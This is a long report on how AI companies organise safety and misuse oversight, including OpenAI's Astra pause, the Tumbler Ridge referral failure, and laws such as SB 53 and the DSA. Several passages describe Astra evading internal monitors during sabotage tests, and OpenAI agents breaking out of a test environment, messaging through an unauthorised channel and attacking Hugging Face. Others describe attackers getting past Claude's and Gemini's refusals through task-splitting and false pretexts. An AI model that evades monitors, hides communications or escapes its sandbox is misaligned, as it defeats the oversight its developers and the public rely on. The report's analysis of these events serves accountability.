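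Outside pressure achieved in two weeks what the staff's warnings had not. Having the safety staff report directly to the chief executive would probably have made little difference, because he himself thought Grok had too many restrictions. A written rule might not have restrained him either, since an owner with that much control can change the rules. The harm was easier to ignore until governments acted because the people in the photographs were not customers whose complaints would show up as lost sales.

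### OpenAI slows down Astra

In August 2026, a written rule helped slow a model down. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, its next model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The company announced its conclusion the next day and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company did so because its Preparedness Framework required it to.

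OpenAI also paused some work because its agents had broken out of a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety.

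OpenAI did less than a strict reading of its framework would require. For a model with Critical cyber abilities, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. OpenAI instead continued the work that met its new security requirements. It could argue that it had not yet confirmed the model's level, and that the new requirements were the safeguards the framework called for. But OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and by 18 August it had planned the update but not made it.

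OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first announcement.

The delay changed the product. In tests with prompts designed to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for the previous model. OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It also chose strict safeguards for the launch, expecting them to block more legitimate work at first than it ultimately wanted, which a product manager would normally resist.

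According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. OpenAI considered this trend serious but released the model anyway, partly because Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security restrictions. Under the framework, Altman or someone he had designated had to decide whether to accept that risk.

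OpenAI has not said who made the August decision, as The Next Web pointed out. Staff under Saachi Jain, the head of safety, probably ran the tests of Astra's cyber abilities, and they sit on the research side. There is no public sign that they met resistance. The case is decent evidence that research leadership does not always prevent a delay, though it is weak evidence of how well an objector in research would do against a determined executive.

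Astra was easier to slow than Bard or Grok because OpenAI had defined the dangerous ability in advance, had tests for it, and had set out in its framework what should happen next. The attack on Hugging Face had also just shown executives what could go wrong. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Forlini, but acknowledged that the incident had made the work more urgent. Without that incident, the same framework might have led to a shorter pause.

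OpenAI also gave some staff a new power to stop work. Under the monitoring procedure it announced on 18 August, an automated system watches models during training and tests. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. These teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, and they do not have to persuade an executive first. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

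The system card describes a similar rule for new Astra models, which must pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI's own staff can use them widely. In both cases, work stops until someone shows that it is safe to continue. The engineers with the failing fraud classifier, by contrast, have to find someone willing to stop their launch, which otherwise goes ahead.

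## What happens to warnings from abuse monitoring after launch

One senior person can stop a release, but a warning about someone already using the product usually has to pass through several teams, each of which can reasonably think it has done its part.

### From a flag to the police

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, from August 2025, describes how the company handles users who may be planning violence. The company's systems send these users' conversations to a small team of reviewers, who know the usage policy and can ban accounts. Staff investigate a limited number of cases further, using structured criteria to assess the risk. If OpenAI finds an imminent and credible risk to other people, it notifies the police. At the time, it was not referring users who might harm themselves to the police, out of respect for their privacy.

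Each step passes the case to people with a different job. An account that scores just below the classifier threshold never becomes a case. The reviewer first decides whether the user broke the rules. A ban settles that question and may also close the ticket, although the user may be just as dangerous the next day. If managers judge reviewers by how quickly they clear the queue, reviewers have little reason to keep a case open by sending it to an investigator.

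Investigators can assess a threat, but they may need a lawyer or an executive to approve a referral to the police. That person will probably read a summary, and two fair summaries of the same conversations might well lead to different decisions. For example, one could describe "a troubled user who named no target or date" and the other "a user who described shootings for several days." If the referral is approved, somebody still has to find the right police force, possibly in another country.

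Investigators also have to pass what they learned to the engineers, researchers and policy writers who can change the product. This step is the easiest to neglect, because the case no longer feels urgent once the company has banned the user, and the people who could fix the underlying problem often have other managers and deadlines.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, eight months after OpenAI banned her ChatGPT account, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured 27 others in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five pupils and an education assistant at the secondary school, before killing herself.

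OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the ban in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). According to the letter, an automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". After the attacker's name became public, the company found that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

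Most of what outsiders know about the debate inside OpenAI comes from the Wall Street Journal. According to The Decoder's summary of the Journal's report, *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, and about a dozen employees discussed what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged senior managers to contact the police, but the managers decided against it. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the activity did not meet the company's threshold for a referral, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". Mother Jones (2026) reports that OpenAI later confirmed the sequence of events. None of these accounts names the manager who made the decision.

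The conversations were still largely secret in the autumn. *B.C. officials “shocked” and “angry”* (Joveski, 2026) covers a later Mother Jones report that the first account had been used to discuss a mass shooting at a shopping mall, among other possible acts of violence. In early December a US judge rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep the records confidential, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). People outside the company cannot judge how clear the warning was in June 2025 until they can read the conversations.

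*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 complaints that people present at the shooting filed in September. The complaints allege that the Intelligence & Investigations team found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the global affairs department, which handles public relations and politics under Chris Lehane, overruled the team. One complaint makes the allegation about Lehane "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something that plaintiffs believe but cannot yet prove.

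Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision or that the investigators reported to him. Intelligence & Investigations and the legal department both report to Kwon, he said, though OpenAI's job advertisements do not name him.

If the plaintiffs are right, the case resembles the conflict that Stamos criticised at Facebook, where the people who interpreted the rules worked for the head of lobbying. If Kwon is right, and the reporting line was the same in June 2025, the investigators were separate from the product, research and public relations departments, and OpenAI still did not call the police. Neither version shows that a different reporting line would have prevented the shooting. Another executive might have applied the same threshold the same way, and nobody knows what the police would have done with a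 referral.

The reporting threshold deserves at least as much attention as the org chart. It requires a threat to be both credible and imminent. An attack eight months away is not imminent, so the managers could have applied the rule correctly and still failed to report a dangerous person.

Banning the user is also an awkward response to a threat that develops slowly. It takes away the tool, but unless staff recognise the person when they return, the company loses the conversations in which it might have seen a plan form. OpenAI's legal defence suggests how much its staff may have missed. The company told the court that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

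Some of the exchanges that OpenAI cites followed updates to ChatGPT in the autumn of 2025, so they presumably took place on the second account. The model was apparently still refusing some of her requests while, according to OpenAI, its staff did not know she was back. Perhaps those refusals never triggered a flag, which would call for a more sensitive classifier. Or perhaps they did and nobody connected the new account with the one banned in June, which would call for better ways to link accounts.

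Information was also slow to travel after the attack. OpenAI already had a meeting planned with British Columbia officials for the next day. The provincial government told 1130 NewsRadio that the company did not mention its concerns about the attacker's conversations. The employees at the meeting may not have known about the account, or may have thought only the police should hear about it. The RCMP confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*.

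### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In the February letter, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible. The company might now refer a user who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts helped with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June. The company also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence.

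It is unclear when the criteria changed. O'Leary dated the work with outside experts to "several months ago", which suggests it began before the shooting. Global News asked OpenAI for the exact date and did not get one. If the new criteria were in force by the end of 2025, the June case would have met them while the attacker was still alive, but somebody would have had to reopen the case to apply them.

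Reopening closed cases is easy to overlook because no one is assigned to do it. After speaking to Sam Altman, Solomon said that OpenAI would review previously flagged cases and report any that met the new standard. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* notes that a company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this.

Altman wrote in an open letter dated 23 April that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not told the police about the account. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) points out that he did not mention the employees who had wanted to report the account, and that OpenAI could reverse its new rules at any time. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, 2026).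 In September the province announced its own lawsuit against OpenAI over the failure to notify the police (Rossland Telegraph, *Attorney General’s statement on B.C. filing legal action against OpenAI*, 2026).

### The privacy case for a high threshold

Six months before the shooting, OpenAI faced the opposite criticism. When it disclosed in August 2025 that it might report users to the police, many people were furious that it was scanning their conversations at all, Al-Sibai reported for the technology site Futurism.

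Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, makes the privacy argument with the shooting in mind, warning that innocent users could face a police investigation "or worse" if companies report too readily. A duty to report would also encourage companies to watch their users more closely. Geist sees no obvious reason why the duty would apply only to chatbots, since technology companies also carry people's emails, text messages and private documents.

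An example with invented numbers shows how much the referral threshold matters. Suppose OpenAI's investigators assess 10,000 users a year who have talked about violence, and ten of them will go on to attack someone. A strict rule might refer 100 users to the police, including three of the ten, while a more flexible rule might refer 2,000, including seven. The flexible rule would alert the police to four more attackers, but also to about 1,900 more people who would never have hurt anyone.

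Whether referring users to the police is worthwhile depends on what the police do next. A phone call from a trained officer is a modest intrusion, but armed police at the door of someone in a mental health crisis could cause the violence the referral was supposed to prevent. A small force might also be unable to follow up a large number of reports. And users who fear the police may stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, so the company would get fewer warnings and the chatbot would have fewer chances to tell those users to get help.

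Lowering the classifier threshold exposes many more people's conversations to reviewers, while loosening the criteria for referring users to the police affects only those whose conversations the company has already read. About a dozen employees had discussed Van Rootselaar's case, so OpenAI could have referred cases like it without scanning anyone else more closely. Telling the police is still a separate harm to privacy, since they can arrest people and OpenAI can only ban them.

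Referral decisions can go wrong whoever makes them. Investigators deciding alone might refer too many users, just as a safety executive who takes the blame for every incident might set too strict a classifier threshold. A lawyer worried about disclosing private conversations might refer too few, while a public relations executive might think mainly about how either mistake would look. OpenAI's use of behavioural experts is sensible for this reason, although they can only advise on the cases that reach them.

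Geist thinks it is fairer to judge a company on whether it had a good process and followed it than on what became clear in hindsight. Outsiders can do that only if they know the process, and Canada's AI minister had to summon OpenAI's executives to learn about theirs. Geist therefore wants companies to publish their standards for escalating cases and yearly totals of referrals. Publishing how often someone more senior refused a referral that investigators had recommended would show more about the balance of power inside a company.

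### How findings get back to the product

Investigators can also prevent harm by finding out how someone got around a safeguard and telling the people who can fix it. Outsiders see little of this work except in threat reports, the accounts of misuse that AI companies publish every few months. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists these reports among its transparency measures, alongside system cards and academic papers. Threat reports are written for the public and for other companies' security staff, so they only partly record what investigators tell their own engineers.

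Anthropic's August 2025 threat report describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to threaten to publish it. Anthropic responded by banning the accounts, then building a classifier for this kind of activity and adding a new detection method. Its investigators and classifier engineers both work in or alongside the Safeguards organisation, which probably made the response easier, though the report does not describe how the finding reached the engineers.

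The report also doesn't give the new classifier's catch rate. In mid-September 2025, a few weeks after the report, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code against about 30 organisations. The attackers had broken their work into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that they were testing a client's defences. Anthropic responded by improving its classifiers again. The case shows why one repair is rarely enough. It doesn't show that the August classifier failed, because Anthropic caught the group and the attackers used a different approach.

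Google's threat analysts work outside Google DeepMind, so they have to pass their findings across a larger organizational boundary. In November 2025 they described a hacker linked to China who got past some of the Gemini model's refusals by claiming to be taking part in a hacking competition. Google said that DeepMind used their findings to strengthen both its classifiers and the model itself, but did not publish how long the findings took to reach DeepMind. A delay matters a good deal here because any user can copy the trick by typing a sentence.

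OpenAI's June 2025 report describes how people probably based in China used ChatGPT to write large numbers of social media comments and to draft a performance review of their own propaganda work. OpenAI banned their accounts. It said that such investigations help it improve its defences, but it did not identify any change to a classifier, a rule or the model's training that resulted from this one.

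OpenAI may have had nothing useful to change. Political comments look much alike, so a classifier that blocked these would also have blocked many ordinary users, and banning the linked accounts may have been the best response. OpenAI may also have made a fix without announcing it, since describing it would help the same people get around it. It could safely publish the number of days between an investigator's finding and the resulting fix, which would show whether warnings were being delayed between Intelligence & Investigations and the engineers in Applied AI Engineering.

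## What laws and outside bodies require of the structure

A company can usually put its misuse safeguards team wherever it likes and move it later, but a few laws, codes and settlements limit that freedom. Some require a particular post and protect the person who holds it, while others only require the company to describe how it governs itself.

In the table, ordinary misuse means abuse such as fraud and harassment, as opposed to catastrophes such as an attack with a biological weapon.

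| Rule | Applies to | Fixes a reporting line? | Requires a responsible person? | Covers ordinary misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 41 | Very large online platforms and search engines | Yes, for the head of compliance | Yes | Yes, where it creates a risk across the service |
| UK Online Safety Act codes | Services where users share content, and search services | Only for one accountable person | Yes | Yes, if the content is illegal |
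| US privacy settlement | Facebook, now Meta | Partly, through a board committee | Yes | No, only privacy |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers of the most capable models that sign it | Partly | Yes, by role | Mostly not |
| California's SB 53 | The largest AI developers | No | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | The largest AI developers, from January 2027 | No | No, since its amendment | No |

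### Rules for online platforms

The Digital Services Act comes closest to prescribing part of a company's org chart. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces Article 41, which requires companies to have a compliance function "independent from their operational functions". Its head must be a senior manager who reports directly to the management body, the company's top leadership. The company cannot remove the head without that body's approval and must give regulators the head's name and contact details.

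Article 41 protects the people who check the safety work but not necessarily the people who do it. A platform could keep its moderators and engineers under the head of product as long as its compliance officers worked elsewhere, so the rule is narrower than Douek's proposal to separate the enforcers. If a fraud classifier were missing half of all scams, the head of compliance could warn the management body directly, but Article 41 gives the head no power to hold back a launch. The protection against removal also depends on the management body, so if the chief executive dominates it, a head of compliance who annoys the chief executive could still lose the job.

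British rules are less demanding but apply to many more companies. Under the regulator Ofcom's codes for the Online Safety Act, a provider should put one senior manager in charge of meeting its duties on illegal content and complaints. That manager answers to the company's highest governing body, according to SCL's *Ofcom publishes final version of illegal harms guidance under Online Safety Act*. RPC's *The Online Safety Act* (2025) notes that Ofcom expects this of all providers and that the codes took effect on 17 March 2025. Ofcom's *Governance and risks management* explains that the regulator borrowed its governance measures from industries with more experience of managing risk because it was not satisfied that governance in the technology sector was "universally good enough".

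The accountable person could be the head of product, so the British rule does not make safety staff independent. It does address the problem with Meta's chatbot standards, which several departments approved though none was clearly responsible for the whole document.

Meta's privacy settlement is much more detailed because regulators wrote it for one company. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had accused Facebook of breaking an earlier privacy order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new 20-year order, which a judge approved in April 2020. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) requires Facebook to appoint compliance officers, including the chief privacy officer for product. A committee of independent directors must approve these officers, and Facebook can remove them only if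 a majority of the committee agrees.

An outside assessor also meets the committee every quarter without management in the room, and cannot base findings mainly on management's assurances. Removing a director from the committee for actions taken in good faith on privacy requires two-thirds of shareholders' votes. If a simple majority were enough, Mark Zuckerberg could decide alone, because he controls most of the votes.

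Facebook must review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch. For the riskier ones, staff must also write down any safeguards they knew of but did not use, and why. A similar rule for misuse would have required Microsoft to record why it did not follow its researchers' suggestion to block the names of living artists in its image generator.

The FTC said the order would end Zuckerberg's "unfettered control" over privacy decisions, and Facebook's *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* (2020) described "fundamental changes" to the company. FTC commissioners Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter dissented. According to Hunton's *How Facebook’s $5 Billion FTC Settlement Is Shaping Compliance*, they thought the order was too weak and objected that it held no individual liable.

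Meta's job cuts among its risk reviewers in 2025 show a different weakness. Michel Protti, who defended automating most of the reviewers' work and told staff about the cuts, was the chief privacy officer for product, a post that the order protects. The order requires a privacy review before launch but does not require a person to do it. Protti may have been right that software made the reviews more accurate. But protection from dismissal only allows an officer to disagree with the chief executive, and it did not protect the reviewers who worked under him.

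### Rules for AI developers

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code's safety chapter, developers of the most capable models should define who is responsible for managing systemic risks, such as large cyberattacks and biological weapons. A compliance template from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2025) includes a section on these responsibilities.

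The code describes one sufficient arrangement. A board committee or another independent body oversees the company's risk management. Executives who run research or product development manage the risks their work creates, and a senior executive who runs neither monitors how well they do it. Auditors check the whole process. This lets safeguards engineers work close to the models and products while someone outside research and product development judges the results. But the code covers only systemic risks, so a company could follow it and still leave its fraud classifier entirely to the head of product.

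California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves the structure to the company. It requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025). The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". The law does not specify those practices, so a company whose safety staff reported to the head of sales could meet this requirement by describing the arrangement accurately.

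The state can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, so whatever the company discloses becomes binding, and lawyers have a reason to keep the framework short and vague. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers, so the embarrassment of a public case might matter more than the fine.

SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses nearly the same threshold but does not count injuries. SB 53 also requires that the model give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. The Tumbler Ridge shooting, which had 35 victims, does not meet this definition.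 Neither does the use of Claude Code to steal data from 17 organisations, because a person was directing the attack.

New York came closer to requiring developers to name a responsible person. The original version of its RAISE Act required them to publish a safety protocol that would "designate senior compliance personnel", according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed that version in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, then signed the amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law replaces the protocol with a framework much like California's, which only has to describe the company's internal governance. Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends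 the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic wrote down

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers responsibility for risk management in four short paragraphs. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the Californian law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the European code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes". These paragraphs do not name any executive or reporting line, or say whether any of the Irish directors are independent. A parent company can normally replace its subsidiary's directors, so this board is probably a weak check on decisions made in San Francisco.

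The framework is more specific about who can propose changes to it. The list includes the heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel. It leaves out the heads of Integrity, Product Policy, and Intelligence & Investigations, although their departments do most of OpenAI's work against misuse. They would have to go through the executive leadership or someone else on the list. Such documents can also go out of date quickly. The Preparedness team lost its dedicated head about two months after the framework was published.

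This document is a public summary, and OpenAI may have given European officials a fuller account of who does what. If the executive responsible for monitoring must not run research or product development, Mia Glaese, the VP of Research and Safety, would be an awkward choice. The chief compliance officer or the general counsel would fit better, and the framework mentions "legal and compliance reviews" of the staff who manage risk.

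Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by two advocacy groups that criticise OpenAI's corporate restructuring, argues that the company left its stronger commitments out of the newer framework, which California can enforce. Under the older Preparedness Framework, for example, the Safety Advisory Group determines whether safeguards are sufficient, but the newer framework only mentions the group's recommendations. The newer framework does refer readers to the older one for details of how OpenAI approves releases, and a court might have to decide whether that reference makes those procedures binding.

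Anthropic also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations under SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The voluntary policy assigns responsibility more clearly, because it makes the Responsible Scaling Officer accountable for carrying it out. It also commits Anthropic to hire an outsider about once a year to check whether the company followed its main procedures, though not whether the results were good.

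SB 53 requires a developer to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days and justify it. Anthropic welcomed the law because it would stop developers from abandoning their safety practices "quietly", and the requirement does make that difficult. But a developer can still change its framework, and it can change a voluntary policy without telling the state.

Still, a short section on responsibility is more than some companies had published before. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared AI developers' oversight bodies in November 2025 and found no public safety framework for three of the developers.

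### The attorneys general's conditions on OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit still controls the corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions. In decisions about safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.

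The Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI nonprofit's board, can require the corporation to reduce a risk or halt a release, which gives people outside management a veto over launches. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested delays to models twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. Kolter said the company had not resisted. His court testimony is good evidence that the committee uses its power, but it does not show what the problems were or whether OpenAI's own staff had already raised them.

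Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can find problems on its own. The committee's members are part-time, and there is no public sign that it has any staff, even though the attorneys general required the corporation to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs. As of September 2026, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. OpenAI had until late October to appoint a second director who would serve only the nonprofit. The two directors it had added by September joined both boards and run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

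The attack on Hugging Face shows why the committee needs its own sources of information. OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel since May. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed testing three days later. The committee had the authority to intervene, but it is not publicly known whether anyone told it about these warnings before the attack. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation.

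Much of this criticism rests on a lack of public information. The committee may have staff whom OpenAI has not announced, or may have heard about the earlier incidents and judged them minor. OpenAI has not explained what counts as a "safety and security" decision. If the term includes fraud, the committee could delay a model because of a weak fraud classifier. If it covers only catastrophic risks, the committee's veto would not help the engineers who found the weakness.

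### Whistleblower protection

An employee who cannot persuade a manager may want to go around the reporting line. SB 53 protects employees who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" when they take a concern to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague with the authority to investigate it. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a catastrophic danger or that the company has broken the law.

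If the employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove with "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This standard is demanding, which helps because an employer can nearly always find another reason for a dismissal.

Large developers must also have a channel for anonymous reports and share those reports at least quarterly with their officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. This makes it hard for a middle manager to keep a warning from the board, the way Jen Gennai allegedly kept her reviewers' objection to Bard from Google's senior leaders. But with quarterly sharing, a warning raised two days before a launch could reach the board too late to affect it.

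CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that earlier drafts protected employees in general, but the final law is narrower. An investigator who works on romance scams probably doesn't qualify, and a weak fraud classifier doesn't count as a catastrophic danger. Ryan Beiermeister's objections to ChatGPT's adult mode would not have counted as one either. Other California laws still protect employees who report illegal conduct, but releasing a model with poor safeguards against fraud may not be illegal.

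Anthropic's own reporting process, by comparison, is open to all its staff. The company commits to protect people who report possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and to tell its board about these reports every quarter, even if an investigation does not substantiate them. It also promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. However, the policy focuses on catastrophic risks.

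### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026, both companies agreed to let outside assessors work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR employees would have access similar to that of Anthropic staff. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

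OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each organisation has an agreed scope and publishes its findings independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay could matter a good deal, because a warning about a model is much less useful after the model's release.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison holds for access, since both can see a problem before the company decides to disclose it. But bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change, and the bank cannot send them away. METR's staff have no such legal authority and are there because Anthropic invited them.

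Anthropic had already made a narrower commitment to outside review. If a Risk Report covers a model that could automate AI research, and the public version leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and comment on it publicly. The reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewer. This should help outsiders judge Anthropic's reasoning about its most capable models, but most misuse doesn't involve automating research.

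The embedded assessors may not help much with ordinary misuse either. The four organisations mainly study models' dangerous abilities, their tendency to deceive and their inner workings. An assessor with full access to Anthropic's systems could examine how well the company detects romance scams, but would probably need a different background and a reason to look.

### Whether outside checks can replace internal independence

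Outsiders are poorly placed to make the daily decisions that determine how well safeguards work. When the hypothetical fraud classifier fails on Tuesday, someone has to decide by Thursday whether to delay the launch or lower the classifier threshold. An embedded assessor might hear about the failure in time to ask questions. A regulator, a court or an annual auditor would find out much later, if at all.

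Outside checks also depend on what a company measures. If a product head never gives engineers time to estimate how much abuse the classifier misses, an auditor will have no estimate to check. The auditor could report that the estimate is missing, but producing one would take access to users' conversations and several weeks of work. An internal team with its own budget could produce these estimates routinely.

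Outsiders could, however, take over part of the job of judging the safeguards by regularly attacking the classifiers and reviewing a sample of the conversations that the classifiers passed. The company's leaders would then get bad news even if their own staff were afraid to deliver it. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement. Those audits would have checked only whether a developer had followed its own safety protocol.

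The Digital Services Act requires both an independent audit and an internal head of compliance, who supervises the company's part in the audit. The head of compliance can tell the auditors where to look, and the auditors' published findings make it harder for the management body to ignore the head's warnings.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, an outside check on the company, can stop a release but has no publicly known staff to look for problems. The outside assessors embedded at the company have the access to do that, but no power to stop a release. The committee's veto would be more useful if the assessors reported to it directly before publishing anything.
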